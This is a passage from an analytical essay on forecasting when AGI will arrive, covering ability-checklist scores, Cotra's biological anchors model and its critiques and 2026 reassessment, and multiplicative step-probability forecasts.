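M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strong areas can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas lower the result more, and when p is 0, the result is the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with an ordinary average of 58% by his figures (one point above the published average). GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with an ordinary average of 27%.

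The 24% depends on arbitrary choices, so it isn't a better estimate of how near AGI is. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number so that the formula works, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement ten times as large would have given 20%. His measure does show clearly how much the weakest area matters. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, its ordinary average would gain three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

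Grouping the abilities more coarsely has the opposite effect. *A minimal dynamical model* assigns eight of the ten to two broader components, one for accumulated knowledge and skill and one for fluid thinking. Memory storage goes into the first group, along with mathematics and writing. GPT-5 averages 66% across that group, which hides its score of zero on memory storage.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn nine points for it, and Reynolds doubts that any number of such points could make a system generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. But changing the weights would help little if AGI needs every ability on the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI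 definitions, reads their definition as requiring a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile.

### From the gaps to a date

Hendrycks and colleagues give no date. In October 2025 they said only that a full score was unlikely within a year. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, went further in an essay with Laura Hiscott. They sort advances in AI into three sizes and decide which size each gap needs. The smallest is the steady gains from ordinary research and engineering. The middle size is a standard breakthrough, comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift, comparable to the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

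| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of a spatial test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 44%, GPT-5 71% and people 89% | Ordinary engineering |
| Grasp of the physical world | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Probably ordinary engineering |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models did 15 to 40 points better on picture puzzles when given a description in words | Ordinary engineering |
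| Spatial memory | On a test called MindCube, GPT-4o scored 39% and GPT-5 60%, still below people | Ordinary engineering |
| Invented facts | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions on one test, Claude models to far fewer | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory storage | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

Some of these grades have better support than others. Scores on SPACE rose by 27 points in 15 months, and at that rate models would have reached the human average around the middle of 2026. For the physical world, Khoja and Hiscott had no similar rise to cite. They argue that general progress tends to improve everything. This is a weak reply to LeCun, who thinks general progress will not bring this particular ability.

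Khoja himself estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If no such model has been released by the end of 2028, his figures imply a 60% chance of a release in the following two years. He has since written, in a note added to his essay with Hiscott, that newer models have made him more confident in the same forecast.

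The 95% threshold is well chosen, because a system with no long-term memory storage can score at most 90%. Even a system with full marks on everything else would need more than half the storage points to pass the threshold.

Extrapolating the total score gives almost the same date. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace would reach 95% around September 2028. But this is misleading because storage scored zero for both models, so its trend stays at zero. The nine other abilities can supply only 33 of the 43 missing points, so extending their trends alone would take the total to 90% in the spring of 2028 and no further. Khoja's date therefore depends on his judgement that a breakthrough in memory is coming, which no score supports yet.

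### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning is learning that continues after a model's release. During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and then freeze them. A user can still teach the model something by putting it in the context window, the text the model can read in one session. When the session ends, the model loses what it was taught unless other software has saved it.

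In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this lack a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said on Patel's podcast that October that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott, writing partly in answer to Karpathy, agree with Patel about which gap is the hardest but disagree with him about how long it will take to close.

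In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) supports his view by pointing out that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort would be wasted if a system that learned like a person were close, because such a system could learn these skills on the job. His evidence shows that companies aren't relying entirely on having such a system soon. They could still expect one, since a company with customers this year has reason to teach its models Excel whatever it expects to invent next year.

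People at Anthropic were more hopeful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He suggested training models to learn better within the context window, or updating their weights while they work. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve the problem in a satisfying way in 2026. Anthropic's staff see results that outsiders do not, but they work for a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. The blogger Zvi, who does not have access to those results, replied to Patel at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

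This stems from a disagreement about what counts as a solution. If a model can read a hundred pages of notes from its earlier work before each task, it may behave as though it remembered. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. They object to search tools for a similar reason, because looking up facts does not give a model a memory of its own. An employer, however, cares whether the work gets done. A good enough workaround therefore counts as a solution in a forecast of economic effects, but on a strict reading of the ten abilities the score for that ability stays at zero.

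### The lists against the systems of 2026

Voss and Jovanović look most mistaken about reasoning. GPT-4 scored zero for it in the table above, but GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning, and working out what other people know and believe. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Voss and Jovanović could still say that such reasoning is not robust, but the gap they described in 2023 has largely closed for problems stated in words.

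Planning has also advanced. Leading models complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a working day, which the models could not do without dividing the work into parts. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 73% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41% on AutomationBench. The AutomationBench score leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the claim that language models have made no progress on planning no longer fits the evidence.

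One of the more surprising changes is in learning from little experience. In 2025 GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which meant inferring a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A year later Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The tests differ, but both require discovering the rules by trial and error.

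This result only partly answers the complaint about data efficiency. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, holds that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Language models are still trained on a large part of the internet first. Astra learned the games quickly, but only after training that no human could get through in a lifetime. The need for so much data may not bother a company that has already paid for the training, but it is a problem for skills on which little data exists, because the model has less to start from.

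Memory has improved mainly through workarounds. Astra scored far higher on the same games when the surrounding software kept its reasoning from one request to the next, so the software had caused part of what looked like a limit on the model's intelligence. But the reasoning was kept for use within a game, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a job over several months. METR's longer tasks have the same limitation because each one starts afresh. Some of them take people two working days, though, which does show that a context window is enough for longer tasks than its critics expected.

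Reliability remains a weakness. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored models on 615 business questions in two ways. Claude Fable 5 got 88% under the standard method but 51% under a stricter one, called Complete Answer scoring. The older GPT-4 Turbo got 64% and 13%. The stricter score has therefore nearly quadrupled, but Claude Fable 5 still missed full credit on about half the questions. These scores also do not measure whether a model succeeds every time it repeats a task, which reliability in the sceptics' sense would require.

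The evidence on generalisation is mixed. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tested models on professional tasks from many fields. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strengths, scoring about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and below 25% in education. The paper attributes this pattern partly to training, which covers tasks close to programming much more thoroughly than specialised professional work. A system that generalised as people do would depend less on practice in each field. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is some evidence that models can generalise, though games with hidden rules are a narrow kind of novelty.

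Continual learning and the physical world are the hardest items to judge, because the scores for both date from 2025. Douglas may have been right about 2026, but the table ends with GPT-5, so it cannot confirm this. The AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of intelligence. A forecaster who ticks abilities off a list has to find them all in one system, and the Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, when OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

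### How far to trust a list

A list of missing abilities may be incomplete. Voss and Jovanović admit that theirs is, and they want a system that takes the initiative, which the ten abilities do not require. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves it unclear whether doing a task when asked is enough. Ben Goertzel, who helped to name AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. None of these lists includes that kind of creativity, unless one counts exercises such as naming many uses for a pencil.

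Borrowing the list from psychology reduces this problem but does not remove it. Psychologists found the ten abilities by studying how people differ, so they would miss any ability that everyone has to the same degree, and a machine might lack it. The best defence of an incomplete list is that it can still show that AGI has not arrived. If AGI requires long-term memory and no system has it, then AGI has not arrived, whatever the list omits. But a system with every listed ability would not necessarily be AGI. Lists therefore give better support to a claim that AGI will not arrive before a certain date than to a claim that it will arrive by then.

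The items also depend on one another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that hard mathematics needs reasoning, and that following a film needs sight, hearing and working memory. GPT-5's faults overlap too. Of its 43 missing points, ten are for processing images and sound, and six are for holding them in working memory. Some of the points lost for reasoning and speed also involve pictures, and Khoja and Hiscott suspect that perception explains most of the remaining trouble with reasoning. Counting these as separate obstacles would overestimate the work left to do. If five gaps each had an 80% chance of closing by 2030, the chance of all five closing would be 33% if they were independent, but 80% if one advance closed them all.

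Single advances have had such broad effects before. Reasoning models brought large gains in both mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the bolder claim that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language gives a system an open-ended range of other abilities. People are different, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. The scores support him only in part, because GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing but none for storing memories.

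Continual learning might be the next advance to close several gaps, because a system that kept learning while it worked could correct its own mistakes and adjust to new fields. But it might not close all of them, since a system could learn continually and still need many examples of each new thing it learned.

Finally, a problem may look hard only because no one has tried a known solution on a large scale. This was probably true of voice. Khoja and Hiscott report that the start-up Sesame AI built better voice models than the biggest companies had, which suggests that those companies had put their effort elsewhere. Visual reasoning also improved quickly without a new paradigm. Sceptics who treated every weakness of GPT-4 as a fundamental barrier would have been wrong about several.

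Memory may turn out the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module of weights that keeps changing as the model gains experience, while the rest stay fixed. The module would have to retain new lessons for months without damaging old ones, so it would again face the problem of catastrophic forgetting. The growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did not raise the storage score, so making the same kind of model bigger is probably not enough. That result is much weaker evidence about what a large, direct effort on memory would achieve, and the companies able to make that effort publish little about their attempts.

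## Forecasting from the computing power of the brain

Forecasting a date from a list of missing abilities requires judging how hard each gap will be to close. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors report, Cotra (2020) avoided most of those judgements by treating computing power as the main obstacle. Because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, she used it as a guide to the computation needed and asked when somebody could afford that much.

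She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from AGI because many narrower systems might together have the same effect, but she calculated the cost of a single model with roughly a person's range of abilities. Her forecast is usually classed as an inside-view model, but three of its four inputs are extrapolated trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the size of budgets. The fourth input, the amount of computation needed, comes from biology.

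### From a brain to a training run

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes a signal about once a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Joe Carlsmith, another analyst at Open Philanthropy, made this estimate and gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17, as Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022) on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

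Cotra raised the figure to 10^16 because machines tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She also compared AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she thought it was about as sophisticated as a bee. Alexander could not see what standard she was using, since AlphaStar and bees have no task in common.

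Training such a model takes far more computation than running it for a second, because a neural network learns from a huge number of examples. The AI researcher Rohin Shah sets out the calculation in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. In simplified form, it is:

training FLOP = F × D × H

Here F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of seconds of experience each example takes.

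Judging by existing networks, a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had about 10^11. Cotra estimated that the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, which gives about 10^13 examples. Training then takes 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H, FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and hers centre on 10^30 × H FLOP.

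Cotra called H the effective horizon, which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word, this is about a second, but for a piece of research it may be years. She had no way to measure the horizon needed to train AGI, so she split the possibilities into three ranges, from one second to 32 years. The effective horizon is a property of training, whereas METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete.

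### Six anchors

Cotra also derived the training requirement from biology in three other ways. The table gives the median requirement for each anchor, from Epoch AI's summary, and the weight Cotra put on that anchor, as reported by Shah and Alexander.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
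| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
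| None of these | More than any of the anchors implies | | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, which would make the forecast somewhat later.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds. That is only ten times what AlphaStar took to train. Cotra adjusted the anchor upwards but still gave it little weight, because if it were right, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

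For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP per second per animal. For the last figure, she treated the average animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals are too few to affect the total much.

### When somebody could afford it

A training run becomes affordable in the first year when:

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms / improvement in algorithms since 2020

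In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. It had recently taken three to four years to halve, but she expected new chips to restore the faster trend. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She thought a government might spend on that scale because of the precedents of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

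She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, until they had reduced it by a factor of between 10 and 100,000.

The calculation below follows the medium-horizon anchor, whose median estimate is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 2020 prices, the training run would have cost $300 quadrillion. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years. The spending limit starts at $200 billion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

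| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $419 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The two amounts cross in 2044. Since 3 × 10^34 is a median, a forecaster who was sure of this anchor would give transformative AI about a 50% chance of being affordable by then. Cotra's curves flatten as they near their limits, so her dates are later than those in this simplified version. To get the full forecast, she calculated what share of each anchor's distribution was affordable in each year and took a weighted average of the shares.

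### The results

Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are actually the chances that someone could afford the final training run by each date. Transformative AI could arrive later if developers lack suitable data or regulation delays them, or sooner if they find a cheaper route or a system with uneven abilities transforms the economy first. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out and rounded the median to 2050.

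She also tested how much her estimate could reasonably change. Shah reports that her most aggressive plausible median was 2040 and her most conservative 2080, although *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives 2090 for the latter. The estimated chance by 2036 varied much more, from 2% on the conservative settings to 45% on the aggressive ones, with a best guess of 18%. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra remembered her original figure as roughly 15%.

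Alexander tried changing the inputs in 2022. He moved weight towards the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and let algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weak evidence that the forecast is robust, because he sped up one trend while slowing the others, so some of the effects cancelled out.

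### Yudkowsky's attack

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses an invented dialogue to argue that the whole approach is misguided, because we can learn almost nothing from biology about how much computation AGI will need. Nobody predicts that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

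The analogy is a good warning against treating any resource the brain uses as a target. However, developers had already found that neural networks improve predictably with more computation, which is a reason to forecast from computation rather than from watts. This finding does not show that a network will match a brain when both use the same amount of computation.

Yudkowsky's second objection concerns changes in method. The date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to chart. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model by using much more computation. Deep learning provided a way a few years later, which nobody in 1988 could have allowed for.

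Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Extrapolating from the growth in ship sizes up to 1858, the scientist predicts that this will happen in 2052. Rockets depended on new ideas, and no trend in ship sizes would have predicted them.

Cotra had accounted for better algorithms by steadily halving the computation required, but Yudkowsky denied that this could represent the effect of new methods. He argued that if methods had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers should have been able to match the best systems of 2021 using 2006 methods and about 50 times the computation, which he thought plainly false.

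In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu gave the partial answer that each method benefits from extra computation only up to a point, but newer methods raise that point, so the best method available at each time may still improve steadily. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the same smooth relation should hold across very different methods, and Cotra's model does not guarantee that it will.

### Moravec's estimate

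Yudkowsky's main example of an earlier forecaster is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system, to estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010, and they did in 2008. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec also predicts AGI for about 2010, but it did not arrive. One explanation is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain but left out the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky replies that each new forecaster corrects the previous one's mistake but keeps the same bad method.

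Several commenters disputed this account of Moravec. Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. Christiano read the book as predicting major effects from AI between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, that is, by 2038. If they are right, Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent and his AGI forecast has not yet failed, so he is a poor example of a method that never works.

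Yudkowsky also expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. He thought that as researchers learned more, the computing power needed to build AGI would fall from the amount evolution used towards the amount needed to run a single brain. He pointed out that Cotra's date fitted Platt's law, an old generalisation that forecasters always put AI thirty years away.

### Whether the model gives an upper bound

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the model useful as a soft upper bound. He reasons that training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, and that by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. A new method could therefore bring the date forward without making the calculation worthless. In *Forecasting transformative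 AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls the approach the best available, but admits that it has much less history behind it than climate modelling.

Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Knowing how much computation will be available doesn't help if nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do with it.

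He conceded one inconsistency. If the method might fail however much computing power it used, AGI could arrive later than Cotra's date, so the same argument could not show that her date was too late. He therefore separated the claim that her calculation reveals very little about timing from the claim that, on his own view of AI, her dates are too late.

AI systems have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which counts against his guess about where progress would stop. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so this progress does not test his exact claim. Karnofsky's defence holds up better against it than Cotra's headline estimate does. Cotra knew that the calculation could be read as an upper bound, but she treated the result as a central estimate. If it is an upper bound, "50% by 2052" is compatible with a high chance of AGI by 2030, so it cannot help in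 choosing between the two dates.

### What held up by 2026

In February 2026 Alexander returned to the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with predicting that computing power would drive progress and that progress would be fairly smooth. Spending and hardware prices were close to her forecasts. He finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to vindicate Yudkowsky's main objection, although he thinks the arrival of reasoning models did change the trend in METR's time horizons.

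He also thinks the anchors worked reasonably well, because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. His use of METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizons is less convincing, because those results concern the tasks a model can complete, and a model might learn to do a day's work from examples that each take a second.

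The large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the computation required would halve every 2.5 years, which is a factor of 1.32 a year, or an improvement of about 30%. Alexander, citing Epoch AI, puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, which means that a given amount of computation becomes three times as useful every year.

### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra admitted she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years. The table gives this and other estimates in the same units.

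| What researchers measured | Time for the computation needed to halve | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Solving a standard set of optimisation problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Six other fields, reviewed in 2013 | 13 to 36 months | 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold |
| Matching the computer chess champion of 1995, after 20 years | 43 months | 1.2-fold |
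| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 24 to 36 months | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold |
| Leading AI models, as Alexander reports from Epoch AI | 8 months | 3.0-fold |

Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found because researchers were working directly on image classification, whereas nobody could yet practise training a transformative model. This argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction, accounting for only about 30% of her error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the error came from Hernandez and Brown's study, which used a fixed and fairly easy target. Alexander reports later research showing that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

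In chess, the measured gain from better software depends on the level of play chosen as the target. Christiano found that 20 years of software improvements would have let someone win the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the computation. It is hardly possible to say how much extra computation the old software would need to match a program from 2015, because it could not make use of that much. The estimate of threefold a year is therefore for recent leading models, and may not apply to everything AGI requires.

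### Recalculating the date

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective computing power, the computation available multiplied by the improvement in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. He puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in computation alone and a threefold improvement in algorithms.

Cotra's inputs, as Shah lists them, imply growth of between 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year from 2020 to 2025 and 2.5-fold a year after that, so they do not give 3.6 for any period. The higher early rate combines her other trends with her expectation that the cost of the largest training run would rise from between $1 million and $8 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. She was therefore closer for the first five years than Alexander suggests, and further off for later years. His comparison for those later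 years relies partly on AI companies' plans.

The corrected date in his review, 2030, comes from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version in 2025. That version also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, which had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Applying the corrections to the medium-horizon calculation above shows their effect without that feature.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the training run becomes affordable |
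|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Computation for the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 2032 |
| Both changes | 2030 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, but only a thousandfold in total | 2043 |

Faster growth in computation doesn't change the date by itself, because spending reaches its limit before 2044 in either case. Faster algorithms make the date 12 years earlier, which supports Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought Cotra's forecast close to 2030.

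As the last row shows, the correction depends on how fast algorithms have improved and also on how long rapid progress can last, which he does not discuss. On a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold improvement is the middle of the range Cotra allowed. If algorithms could improve no further than that, reaching the limit in six years instead of 25 would hardly matter. For faster algorithmic progress alone to bring the forecast to 2032, algorithms must improve about 500,000-fold, five times the highest limit she considered.

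Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong, so AGI may not arrive then. He goes too far in saying that dates around the 2050s are no longer plausible, because the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey still chose 2050, although for a very demanding definition of AGI.

### Why one input mattered so much

Much of the early criticism was about the anchors, which differ by many orders of magnitude. But effective computing power in Cotra's model grows about tenfold every 2.6 years until spending reaches its limit, so a tenfold error in the training requirement changes the date by less than three years. Errors in a growth rate compound, so over ten years an improvement of 1.32-fold a year comes to 16-fold, whereas threefold a year comes to 59,000-fold.

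A sensitivity test can miss such an error if it covers too narrow a range of values. In his 2022 review, Alexander counted it in the model's favour that the result was not very sensitive to algorithmic progress. But the shortest halving time he tried was 18 months, and he now accepts a figure under eight months. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already objected that Cotra used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges that change over time. Ranges would have given more probability to early dates than her model did, which put only about 8% before 2030.

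Other readers could find the fault because Cotra had published her inputs and said which ones she trusted least. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander considers that mistaken, but Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing how little evidence supported the forecast of algorithmic progress. Years later, others could replace that forecast and keep the rest of the model. Nobody can correct a survey median this way, because the respondents do not show how they reached their estimates.

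Publishing the inputs does not help with an obstacle the model leaves out. If AGI needs a way to keep learning after release, and more computation does not provide one, the model's forecast date would be too early even if every figure in it were correct.

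## Forecasting from a chain of steps or milestones

Cotra reduced the question of timing to one main obstacle, the cost of computing power. Other forecasters think several things have to happen first, such as inventing new algorithms, building chip factories and avoiding a major war. They estimate each one separately and then combine the estimates.

To forecast whether AGI will arrive by a fixed year, they can multiply the probabilities of the necessary steps. For three steps A, B and C:

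P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) × P(C, if A and B happen)

The formula is exact as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by simulating the time between milestones. They choose a range of plausible durations for each stage, and a computer draws one duration from each range and adds them up to get a date. After thousands of repetitions, the share of dates before 2035 is the forecast probability that AGI will arrive before then. Adding up the median durations can give a different answer. Suppose each of two stages is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 11 years. The medians add up to 10 years, but the median of the nine possible totals is 13, because a stage can overrun by more than it can finish early.

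An early tool of this kind was The Uncertain Future, a web application that the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, developed mainly in summer 2008. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced it as a way to move AI forecasting from storytelling to probability distributions. Users entered how likely they thought it was, for example, that human-level AI is possible in principle or that Moore's law would continue until 2020. The tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* addresses the case of a user who enters 5% for something whose real probability is one in a million. That mistake alone would make the product of a chain of probabilities 50,000 times too high.

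### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting tournaments, and Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK.

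The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require large-scale deployment by 2043, and called it transformative AGI. The table lists their steps. The last column shows the final result if only that step's probability rose by 10 percentage points, or to 100% if it was already above 90%.

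| Step, assuming the steps above it succeed | Probability | Product so far | Final result if only this step is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 0.47% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | 0.50% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% | 3.8% | 0.65% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 0.47% |
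| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 0.49% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 0.46% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show how they derived some of these numbers. For depressions, they assumed that a severe one occurs every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance of derailment. But their explanations for the algorithms and for fast learning begin with "Hard to say".

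No single step matters much on its own, but raising all of them together has a large effect.

| Change to all ten steps | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Each probability 10 points higher, up to 100% | 2.3% |
| Each chance of failure halved | 12% |

Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of 58% to give a combined probability of 0.4%, and 79% to 92% to reach the judges' range of 10% to 45%. Raising each of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates by 30 percentage points, capped at 100%, would give about 20%, although they thought that exceeding 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities.

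The headline figure is also a poor guide to the probability of AGI in the sense of a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The first two steps, which come closest to that, have a joint probability of 24%. Removing the steps about cost, robots and mass production but keeping the five possible derailments gives about 9%. This figure is rough, because the chances of war and regulation are based on the assumption that cheap AGI is already on its way. Most of the reduction from 24% to 0.4% comes from requiring AGI to be cheap and plentiful by the deadline.

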